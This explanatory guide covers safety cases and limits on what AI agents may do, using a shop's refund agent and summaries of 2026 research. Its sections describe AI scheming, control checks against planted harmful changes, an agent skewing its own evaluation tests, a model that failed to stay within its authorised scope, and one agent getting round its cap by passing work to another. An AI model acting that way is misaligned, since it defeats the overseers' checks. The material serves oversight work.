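*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A safety case divides a top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly.

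Each step also needs a reason the evidence supports the claim. For example, 2,995 clean test cases support the owner's readiness claim because the cases resemble real requests and the grader recognises forbidden refunds.

A defeater is a fact that would undo a claim or break the link between the claim and its evidence. For example, the agent may have been able to read the clerks' decisions during the test. The owner can refute it by checking the logs, remove it by restoring the database and testing again, or narrow the claim so that it no longer matters. If she can't do any of these, she has to record it as an open doubt and decide whether to accept it.

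### The RobotCorp case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a much harder example. An invented company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. The researchers spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and the manager who has to decide.

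The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

RobotCorp can't establish this by trying the agent out. To be 95% confident, it would need about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or roughly 7,500 years for one company. It also couldn't score each period until the products reached the end of their lives.

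The argument instead divides the permitted risk among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| A person misuses the agent | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent makes a mistake | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal the company doesn't share | 1 in 40,000 |

These add up to 1 in 10,000. Adding them is valid even if the causes are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Barrett and colleagues leave misuse and mistakes to other safety cases, so theirs covers only a quarter of the permitted risk.

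A scheming agent could harm people through the code it writes or by interfering with RobotCorp's own systems. The researchers haven't yet divided the 1 in 40,000 between these two routes. Their draft allots all of it to the code route, which leaves none for interference.

For the code route, the case relies on three lines of defence. The first is the claim that the agent can't scheme successfully. The second is a set of physical limits on the robot that software can't override. The third is a system for checking code. It blocks any change that doesn't match an approved requirement, runs several different automatic checks, and looks for harmful behaviour spread over many small changes. Two people also review anything relevant to safety. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and withdraws its recent code.

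Testing defences separately can avoid an impossible number of trials, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt one harmful change in three months, the code checks miss 1 in 100 such changes, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 400 of those missed. The chance of harm is then 1/100 × 1/400, or 1 in 40,000. Showing each rate separately would take 299 trials without a failure for the code checks and about 1,200 for the physical limits, while showing the combined rate directly would take about 120,000.

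But the 1 in 400 figure has to hold for the changes that the code checks miss. If the engineers who designed the physical limits misunderstood the robot in the same way as those who wrote the code checks, the limits might fail on 1 in 10 of those changes. The chance of harm would then be 1 in 1,000, 40 times the permitted level.

Barrett and colleagues don't claim that the agent is safe to deploy. They mark all the evidence for the code checks as still "to be gathered", and they set no figure for how many harmful changes the checks must catch. One of the 18 defeaters they list is that nobody has derived the target of 1 in 10,000. So they changed the manager's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and collecting the evidence. That decision carries much less risk, because RobotCorp can stop the project at any time.

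The search for defeaters improved the argument considerably. RobotCorp had taken part of it from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its own use of Gemini. That case assumed that oversight which works on human employees would also work on an AI agent. The researchers found that no measurement could support or refute this, so they withdrew the assumption. The new case instead requires the checks to catch a stated share of planted harmful changes, even if the agent writes code as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. Four defeaters to the old assumption no longer applied, including the objection that an agent produces more code than people can read.

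The Google case was also a poor fit because it concerned severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues take to mean losses above $1 billion, and because it depended on controls inside Google that a customer doesn't get with the model. They recommend that developers give customers a safety case for the model that lists the conditions under which its claims hold. A shop could ask its vendor for such a list even if the vendor has no full safety case.

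### Kinds of argument in use

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies that they had collected by August 2025. They distinguish six kinds of argument, to which the last column adds a version for the refund agent:

| Kind | Reasoning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of control together meet the requirement | The scaffold blocks late requests, and a clerk checks a sample of the rest |
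| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted one | The agent pays no more forbidden refunds than the clerks did |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | The agent pays a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases |
| Causal | The developers have found and dealt with the causes of failure | Past errors came from an outdated delivery database, which the shop now refreshes hourly |
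| Capability-oriented | The system is unable to do the harm | The agent can't pay more than $100 |
| Normative | The developers followed a recognised standard | The shop followed an industry standard for managing AI |

A safety case can combine several types of evidence. Most of the studies make a conditional claim, such as that a system is safe for certain users and kinds of input, and support it with tests. Other types of evidence include formal proofs, expert judgement, risk models, records from live use and analysis of a model's internal workings.

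Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses. Comparative arguments often don't establish that the accepted system is itself safe enough. The refund agent's owner would have this problem if she compared the agent with clerks whose error rate nobody had measured. Many cases also don't state how recent the evidence is, what it covers, or whether the pieces are independent of each other. At most 10% of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after deployment.

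Developers of frontier models have begun to adopt safety cases for training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability.

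The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company says its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions, so outsiders still have to take much of the result on trust.

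### Bias and paperwork

People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a polished safety case can be very coherent because its writers left out facts that didn't fit. A score has a similar problem because its designer chooses the weights, but the designer can commit to them before seeing the results.

They suggest making the search for defeaters part of the work and asking specific questions, such as whether the case holds together only because someone drew the system's boundary too narrowly, and whether it records the views of experts who disagree. This had some effect at RobotCorp, where the team gave up on the original deployment decision. But the people looking for defeaters had also written the argument. Their draft kept the claim that the agent can't scheme successfully, even after they had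 described it as flawed. They also checked whether the argument was coherent only because it left things out, and recorded that they had found no sign of this. An outsider might have been less forgiving, so the refund agent's owner should ask someone who doesn't want the launch to write the list of defeaters.

A second objection is that a safety case can become paperwork that nobody thinks about. Barrett and colleagues take this seriously, partly because companies are in a hurry and partly because an AI model can now write a convincing case that no person has understood. The agent under review could even influence its own case, for example by writing some of the tests that count as evidence.

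The researchers propose that the decision-maker should show that she understands the safety case. She would explain it in her own words, predict how it would change if one piece of evidence were wrong, and try to find an error planted by a colleague. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. When the researchers drafted such statements themselves, they found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. They haven't yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker, and RobotCorp is invented, so the study can't show that companies with safety cases make better decisions.

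### Evidence that shares an assumption

Pieces of evidence can depend on the same hidden assumption, just as two alarms can depend on the same incomplete log. RobotCorp's automatic checks are meant to miss different problems, but the only reason to think they do is that someone chose them for that purpose. If the agent helped to write the checks, they might all miss the same problems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives physical examples: backup components may depend on the same power supply or software, and parts that work individually can fail together because their assumptions conflict.

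The refund agent's owner has this problem with photos, because clerks decide which test refunds are forbidden, regrade the results for the audit, and check a sample of live refunds. A forged photo good enough to fool the clerks would get past all three checks.

Suppose there is a probability s that such a forgery is in use, and that otherwise each check misses a bad agent with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that all k checks miss it is

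s + (1 − s) × mᵏ.

With m = 10% and three checks, the chance is 0.1% if s is zero. If s is 5%, the chance is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. A fourth check by the same clerks would reduce it only to about 5.0%, and no number of further checks could bring it below 5%.

An argument doesn't remove the shared assumption, but the owner can state it there and has a reason to test it. She could give the same 100 planted refunds to two checks. If each check misses ten, and eight of the refunds they miss are the same, the second check adds very little. RobotCorp's case requires a similar measurement for its automatic checks. A score hides the problem, because three good results from the same clerks look like three separate reasons to launch.

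### A safety case for the refund agent

The owner's top claim could be that version 3.2 of the agent, working within the scaffold's limits, will rarely pay a forbidden refund, and that the shop will stop it before such payments add up to a serious loss. Six smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Main evidence | Defeater to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scaffold never pays more than $100, pays twice for one order or pays a late request | A proof about the scaffold | The agent has another route to the payment system |
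| 2. The agent pays a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 2,995 new test cases without an error | Customers have started using a trick that isn't in the test |
| 3. The test results are correct | An auditor's check of a random sample, and planted errors | The clerks can't recognise a good forgery |
| 4. Someone will notice soon if the error rate rises sharply | Checks of live refunds, and secret drills | The clerk has stopped reading the cases carefully |
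| 5. The agent stops when told to | Stop drills at different times of day | A second copy of the agent is still answering emails |
| 6. The agent pays the refunds that the shop owes | A check of refused requests | Customers whom the agent wrongly turns away during the chat never file a request |

Claim 6 is about whether the agent is useful, not whether it is safe.

The whole case is less certain than each claim in it. If each of the six claims had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 30%. To keep that total at 5%, the owner could limit each claim's chance of being wrong to about 0.8%. Claim 2 would then need about 4,800 clean cases instead of 2,995. She might reasonably decide that the extra testing isn't worthwhile for an agent that can lose $100 at a time, but she should then avoid describing the whole case as 95% certain.

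The defeater beside claim 3 needs the most attention because it also threatens claims 2 and 4. The owner could test it by asking a random sample of customers who received refunds based on photos to send back their items, and having someone inspect them. Collecting more photos wouldn't help, since the same clerks would judge them. If all 299 customers in a sample returned damaged items, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of these refunds go to undamaged ones. She would have to count every item that never arrived as a possible error, because a customer with an undamaged lamp has a good reason not to send it.

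This check would take a few weeks and require some postage. Until it is done, she could limit the top claim to refunds that don't depend on a photo, where the evidence is already much stronger.

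## Deciding how much the agent may do alone, and when to take it back

However good the safety case is, the refund agent's owner has to decide which refunds the agent may pay without asking, the maximum amount, and what would make her withdraw that permission.

### Permission and capability

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval. The researchers, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, rate each agent on two scales. Levels C1 to C5 describe what the agent can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation, and levels A1 to A5 describe what the company allows it to do.

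*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a deployment readiness scale from 0 to 4, which also works mainly by limiting what an agent may do. The table shows roughly where different permissions for the refund agent would fall on the two scales. The phrases in quotation marks describe the human's role.

| What the refund agent may do | Zheng and colleagues | Sure |
|---|---|---|
| Run in a copy of the shop's systems, without sensitive data | Not on the scale | 0, experimental |
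| Look up one order when a clerk asks | A1, "hands on" | 1, assisted |
| Recommend a decision, which a clerk carries out | A2, "instructions on" | 1, assisted |
| Prepare a payment, which goes out once a clerk approves it | A3, "eyes on" | 2, supervised |
| Pay up to $100 alone, while clerks watch and can cancel payments | A3, "eyes on" | 3, controlled |
| Pursue a goal such as "settle every complaint within a day", within fixed limits but with nobody watching each step | A4, "mind on" | 4, assured |
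| Run the refund department under a policy that managers set | A5, "mind off" | Not on the scale |

The scales differ most in the middle. A3 covers an agent that waits for approval before paying, and also one that pays first if someone can reverse the payment or limit the damage. The distinction between these two agents matters most to the shop, and only Sure's scale makes it. Sure's step from level 3 to level 4 mostly adds evidence, such as records that let someone replay a decision. Sure thinks most companies should begin at levels 1 and 2, but illustrates the framework with invented cases and reports no trial of it.

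Zheng and colleagues choose a level by starting from the highest one the agent's capability allows and asking whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down one level and ask again. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the agent. Each company defines "acceptable" through its own risk assessment, so two companies could follow the procedure correctly and reach different answers.

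They describe two systems that their company uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It is capable of C4, but the company allows only A3, because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data without anyone noticing. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company allows only A2, where it gives advice and people act on it. A wrong conclusion could endanger workers, and engineers can't undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well.

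Because the two scales are separate, the company can move the first system from A3 down to A2 without reassessing its capabilities. Likewise, if the refund agent's vendor releases a more capable model, the agent gets no new permissions until the owner has a reason to grant them.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends new evidence before any expansion of an agent's scope, tools or authority. It also recommends that when one agent passes work to another, the second agent be able to do only what both have permission to do. Otherwise, the refund agent could get around its $100 cap by passing a $500 refund to the shop's purchasing agent.

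### Setting the refund agent's limits

If the agent handles N requests a week, makes serious errors at a rate of p, and can lose at most L dollars per error, the expected loss is at most N × p × L dollars a week. At the owner's limit of 1 error in 1,000, the agent would issue one forbidden refund a week on average, with an expected loss of at most $100, although about 8% of weeks would have three or more such refunds.

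She can use the same formula to set tighter limits when the evidence is weaker. With 299 clean test cases, she can claim only that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To keep the expected loss at $100 a week, she could give the agent 100 requests a week and leave the rest to the clerks, or give it all 1,000 with a cap of $10 each. Once she has 2,995 clean cases, she can give it all 1,000 requests with a cap of $100 each.

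Whether a clerk should approve refunds depends on what the approval costs. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes per refund and earns $20 an hour, so each check costs $1. Checking all 1,000 would cost $1,000 a week and prevent at most $100 in losses. If the clerk notices 80% of forbidden refunds, a check is worth its cost only when

(chance of an error) × $100 × 0.8 > $1,

so the chance of an error must be above 1 in 80. The clerks should spend their time on requests that are much riskier than average.

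Refunds that depend on a photo may well be that risky. Until the shop has tested whether its clerks can recognise a good forgery, the owner could ask these customers to send the item back first.

The agent can also waste money even when it makes no payments. The World Economic Forum warns that repeated planning and tool calls can run up large bills for model use, and suggests capping spending or the cost per task.

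### When nobody can undo the action

If the shop recovers a share u of what it loses, the expected loss falls to N × p × L × (1 − u). With the 54% recovery rate from the rollback drill, the expected loss would be $46 a week instead of $100. The cap keeps this difference small, so the refund agent's owner could accept payments that she can never recover.

The answer changes when an irreversible action has no such cap. Suppose the owner considers letting the agent delete business customers' accounts on request. There are 20 such requests a week, nobody can restore a deleted account, and a wrong deletion would cost the shop $20,000. With the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $400 a week, but the shop would actually lose nothing in most weeks and $20,000 at once about once a year.

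To bring the expected loss down to $100 a week, she would need an error rate of 1 in 4,000. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 12,000 cases without an error, which is more deletion requests than the shop receives in 11 years. Having a person check a deletion costs $1, which is worth paying whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 16,000. A person should therefore approve every deletion, although the same agent may pay small refunds alone.

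She could also make the action reversible. If the scaffold hides an account for 30 days before deleting it, a customer who complains in time gets it back, and a clerk could undo most wrong deletions in a few minutes. Zheng and colleagues similarly contrast an agent that changes code in a system that keeps every earlier version with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. They warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. Even a reversible change does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time.

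### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Most jobs fall between full approval and none, so the owner needs a way to choose which cases a person sees. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present one in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Their method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), measures the agent and its human reviewers as one system.

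In the version they tested, the agent finishes each case and states how confident it is. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the result. Otherwise, a person reviews it. The reliability of the whole system is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

where

- R is the share of all cases that end correctly
- c is the share that the system accepts without review
- a is the share of those accepted cases that the agent got right
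- a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly.

For example, if the system accepts 80% of cases, the agent is right in 95% of those, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, R is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 94%.

A higher threshold usually raises a, because the system then accepts only the results the agent is surest of. But it also lowers c, so people have more to review. If every review costs the same, the cheapest threshold is the one that meets the reliability target with the fewest reviews. The method finds and tests it in five steps:

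1. Run the agent on a representative set of cases, and record its answer, its confidence and whether it was right.
2. Divide the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set.
3. Try the possible thresholds on the development set, and choose the one that meets the target with the fewest reviews. The agent doesn't have to run again, because the threshold only affects what happens after it has finished.
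4. Freeze that threshold.
5. Apply it to the held-out set. Replace a with its 95% confidence bound, the lowest value still compatible with the results, and calculate R again. The system qualifies only if this lower figure reaches the target.

If the system fails, the owner needs new held-out cases for the next attempt, just as she needs new test cases after repairing the agent.

An agent's confidence in its own work is poor evidence of whether it got any single case right. The method requires only that higher confidence go with fewer errors on average, and the development cases show whether this holds.

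### What 16 systems needed

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 systems and 750 clinical cases, from a benchmark that many of the same researchers had built. In each case, an agent searches a patient's record to answer an audit question, such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan, and answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". The researchers used half of the cases for development and held out the other half for testing. The target was 76%, and they assumed that reviewers get 90% of their cases right.

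The table shows four of the systems. The last column gives the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated R | Lower bound on R | Qualified | Reviewers must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes | 80.5% |
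| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No | No rate is enough |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only on paper | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review, mainly because its confidence predicted its errors less well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones had almost no correlation with accuracy.

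GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems and needed little review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but it didn't qualify because the lower bound was below the target, at 72.5%. Better reviewers wouldn't have made it qualify. They would see only 10.9% of the cases, so even perfect reviewers would raise the bound by only about 1 percentage point.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in all 750 cases, which left few thresholds to choose from. On the development set, no threshold met the requirement unless it sent every case to a person, in which case the system qualifies only because people do all the work.

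The researchers had added a safety margin of 5 percentage points when choosing thresholds, so with a target of 76%, a system had to reach 81% on the development cases to go forward. A threshold that only just works on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones. When the researchers repeated the procedure for 31 targets with all 16 systems, the margin raised the share of thresholds that qualified from 46% to 95%. The margin works by sending more cases to people, and the 95% includes systems that qualified by sending every case to review. With 496 combinations of system and target, a few may also have qualified by luck.

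Comparing systems at a single target can also mislead. Two other systems, Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available to Qwen was much stricter than necessary.

A simpler rule did about as well as confidence alone. It sent a person every "indeterminate" answer, plus other answers with low confidence. The researchers had expected this to be wasteful, but on average it required review for 48.9% of cases, against 53.0% for confidence alone, because the "indeterminate" answers were wrong much more often. The refund agent's owner could also choose cases by kind, for example by sending every claim about a missing parcel to a clerk. She would have to check from time to time that these claims are still the risky ones.

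The results also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent broke a rule about how to investigate the case, sometimes while reaching the right answer. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### The ceiling that reviewers set

No clinician reviewed the cases in this study. The 90% success rate for human reviewers, a_h, is an assumption, and Chatrath and colleagues attach no statistical confidence to it. It also limits the whole system to 90%, because R is a weighted average of a and a_h, and the agents were right in fewer than 90% of the accepted cases at every threshold observed. The system reached 90% only when people reviewed everything.

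When the researchers lowered this assumption to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 thresholds sent every case to a person. Even 80% may be optimistic, because the cases an agent is unsure of are probably harder than average for people too, and reviewers may pay less attention over time. Chatrath and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

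For the refund agent, the ceiling is a serious problem because the target is so much higher. Suppose the owner wants the agent and the clerks together to make a serious error in at most 1 in 1,000 cases, and she sends 10% of requests to clerks who get 1% of them wrong. The clerks' errors alone would reach that limit (10% × 1% = 1 in 1,000), so the agent would have to handle every other request without a serious error. If the clerks are worse than the agent, sending them more requests makes the whole system less reliable.

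She should therefore measure a_h by planting forbidden requests among the cases that clerks review. The last column of the table turns the assumption into a requirement that a hospital can test. Under this rule, a hospital using GPT-5.4 would need reviewers who are right at least 80.5% of the time.

R also counts every failure equally, so a wrongly deleted account counts the same as a forbidden $20 refund. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with an optional limit on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%, which is about 30 cases in a test of 2,995. If the agent made no wrong deletion during the test, the average loss is zero. Their method for estimating uncertainty would also give zero, because it repeatedly redraws the same test cases and can't produce a loss that never occurred. They recommend reporting "insufficient evidence" when the sample contains too few severe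 cases, which will usually be right for rare disasters.

### Moving up, and moving down

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose that agents earn permission in stages. They write about agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, where a wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place. Of the 12 benchmark studies they reviewed, only one repeated its runs, and none measured whether the agents' confidence matched their accuracy. In one study, the model that did best on solvable tasks was worst at recognising unsolvable ones. They conclude that current evidence justifies only assistive roles for agents in that field.

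Their stages would suit the refund agent with small changes. After passing a benchmark, the agent would:

1. process old requests, so that the owner can compare its decisions with the clerks'
2. draft decisions on live requests while clerks decide independently
3. prepare payments that clerks approve
4. pay small refunds alone.

The agent moves up one stage at a time, after passing a test, and moves down when it fails. Angelidis and colleagues reserve the last stage for low-consequence tasks and would revoke permission there "on any drift", meaning any gradual change in how the agent performs.

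For refunds, that rule would be too strict if a single error counted as drift. Suppose clerks check a random tenth of the agent's decisions, about 100 a week. If the agent were at the owner's target of 1 error in 1,000, there would still be a 33% chance that the clerks found at least one error in any four weeks. If she counted only two or more errors in four weeks as drift, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 6%. If the agent's error rate rose tenfold, she would still catch it in about 91% of four-week periods. These figures assume that the clerks recognise every error they see.

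The owner could write down rules like these before launch:

| What happens | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|
| Clerks find one forbidden refund in their sample | The same as before, while clerks check other recent refunds of that kind |
| Clerks find two within four weeks | Prepare payments for approval |
| The agent fails a stop drill | Prepare payments for approval, until it passes a new drill |
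| The vendor changes the model | Prepare payments for approval, until it passes new tests |
| The agent pays more than $100, or pays twice for one order | Nothing |

The last rule is the strictest, even though a $101 payment costs the shop little, because the owner had a proof that the scaffold would never allow such a payment. If one happens, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false, and she no longer knows which of the other limits hold.

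The shop also needs enough clerks for the lower levels. At three minutes per request, approving 1,000 requests a week takes 50 hours. If the shop dismisses its refund clerks after a successful launch, the owner will find it very hard to withdraw the agent's permission. The World Economic Forum wants the organisation to confirm, before an agent goes live, that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and return to the earlier way of working without delay.

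### What to repeat after a change

Requalification means repeating the tests and the decision, which can take minutes or weeks depending on what has changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases. The examples for the refund agent are invented.

| What changed | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The target, the reviewers' success rate or the cost of review | Recompute the threshold from the existing results | Planted errors show that clerks are right 97% of the time instead of 99% |
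| The definition of success, or the way the grader applies it | Rescore the saved records, if they contain everything the new grader needs | The owner learns that one kind of photo in the test set was forged |
| The agent, its scaffold, its tools, its environment or the mix of cases | Run the agent again on test cases | The vendor updates the model, or the shop starts selling furniture |

Some changes belong in two rows. If the shop cuts the deadline for reporting damage from 30 days to 14, both the grader and the agent's instructions need the new rule, so the owner has to run the agent again. She can reuse her old test cases, with corrected answers, if neither her team nor the vendor has used them to improve the agent.

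Chatrath and colleagues leave it to others to design the monitoring that would show when an agent needs requalification. The owner will know about a new refund policy, but she may not know that the vendor has changed the model or that a password has expired overnight.

### A readiness contract

Levy and Berger give an example from the legal department of a large aerospace company, where an employee without engineering training had built an agent that handled sensitive work. When someone asked how the company would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, and who would get the alert, nobody knew.

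They propose a readiness contract, a short list of conditions that must hold for people to rely on the agent. Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents, and it has five conditions. Adapted to the refund agent, they would be:

1. The agent can reach the refund policy and the order database.
2. Sample questions about the policy return the current version.
3. The payment tool responds in test mode and returns the expected fields.
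4. Each decision contains an order number, an amount and the policy rule that the agent applied.
5. The agent has a current owner, and someone to contact if she is away.

Software checks the conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, such as a new model or new permissions. If a condition fails, the agent's next answer may still be right, but people shouldn't treat the agent as fully ready. For an unimportant agent, Levy and Berger would only notify the owner. For an agent that does regular work, they would alert an administrator and possibly restrict it until it passes again.

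These checks can't show whether a lamp was broken, but they take few resources to run and protect against the shop's largest potential loss. Checking the first condition every hour would limit the loss from a broken policy database link to about $600, provided the scaffold stops payments when a check fails.

Levy and Berger tested a prototype auditor, a customised version of ChatGPT that reads evidence about an agent and judges whether it is ready. They wrote six scenarios and decided beforehand what the auditor should conclude:

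| Scenario | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|
| A required document is unavailable | Not ready |
| A field is missing from the agent's output | Not ready |
| A record of the agent's work contains a tool error | Not ready |
| The agent has no valid owner | Not ready |
| Nobody can confirm that a source is up to date | Unknown |
| The auditor can't inspect the agent's private settings | Not verifiable from outside |

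The auditor reached the expected decision all six times. At 95% confidence, this shows only that it would fail in fewer than 39% of similar scenarios, and real faults may be less obvious than those in the test. Levy and Berger acknowledge that they wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and that they haven't measured how often the auditor misses faults or raises false alarms. The auditor also needs to be checked, because it depends on a model that can change without notice. For the refund agent, ordinary code could test at least the first four conditions and would be less likely to change unexpectedly.

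### Whether the owner keeps the rule

All these rules depend on someone applying them even when that is expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a major product planned for October, because of internal test results. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One can defend the change because a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on, but the old pledge would have mattered most when pausing meant falling behind.

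One decision concerned a single release and the other a general rule, so they don't show which company is more careful. But in both cases, the company that stood to lose from stopping also decided whether to stop.

The refund agent's owner is in the same position. If clerks find a second forbidden refund in the week before Christmas, she will be tempted to decide that it doesn't count. She could leave that decision to the finance manager, who has no stake in the launch. She could also build the rule into the scaffold, so that every payment is held for approval as soon as a clerk records the second error. Only the finance manager could then lift the restriction. The owner could still ask a developer to remove the rule, but she would have to do it openly.
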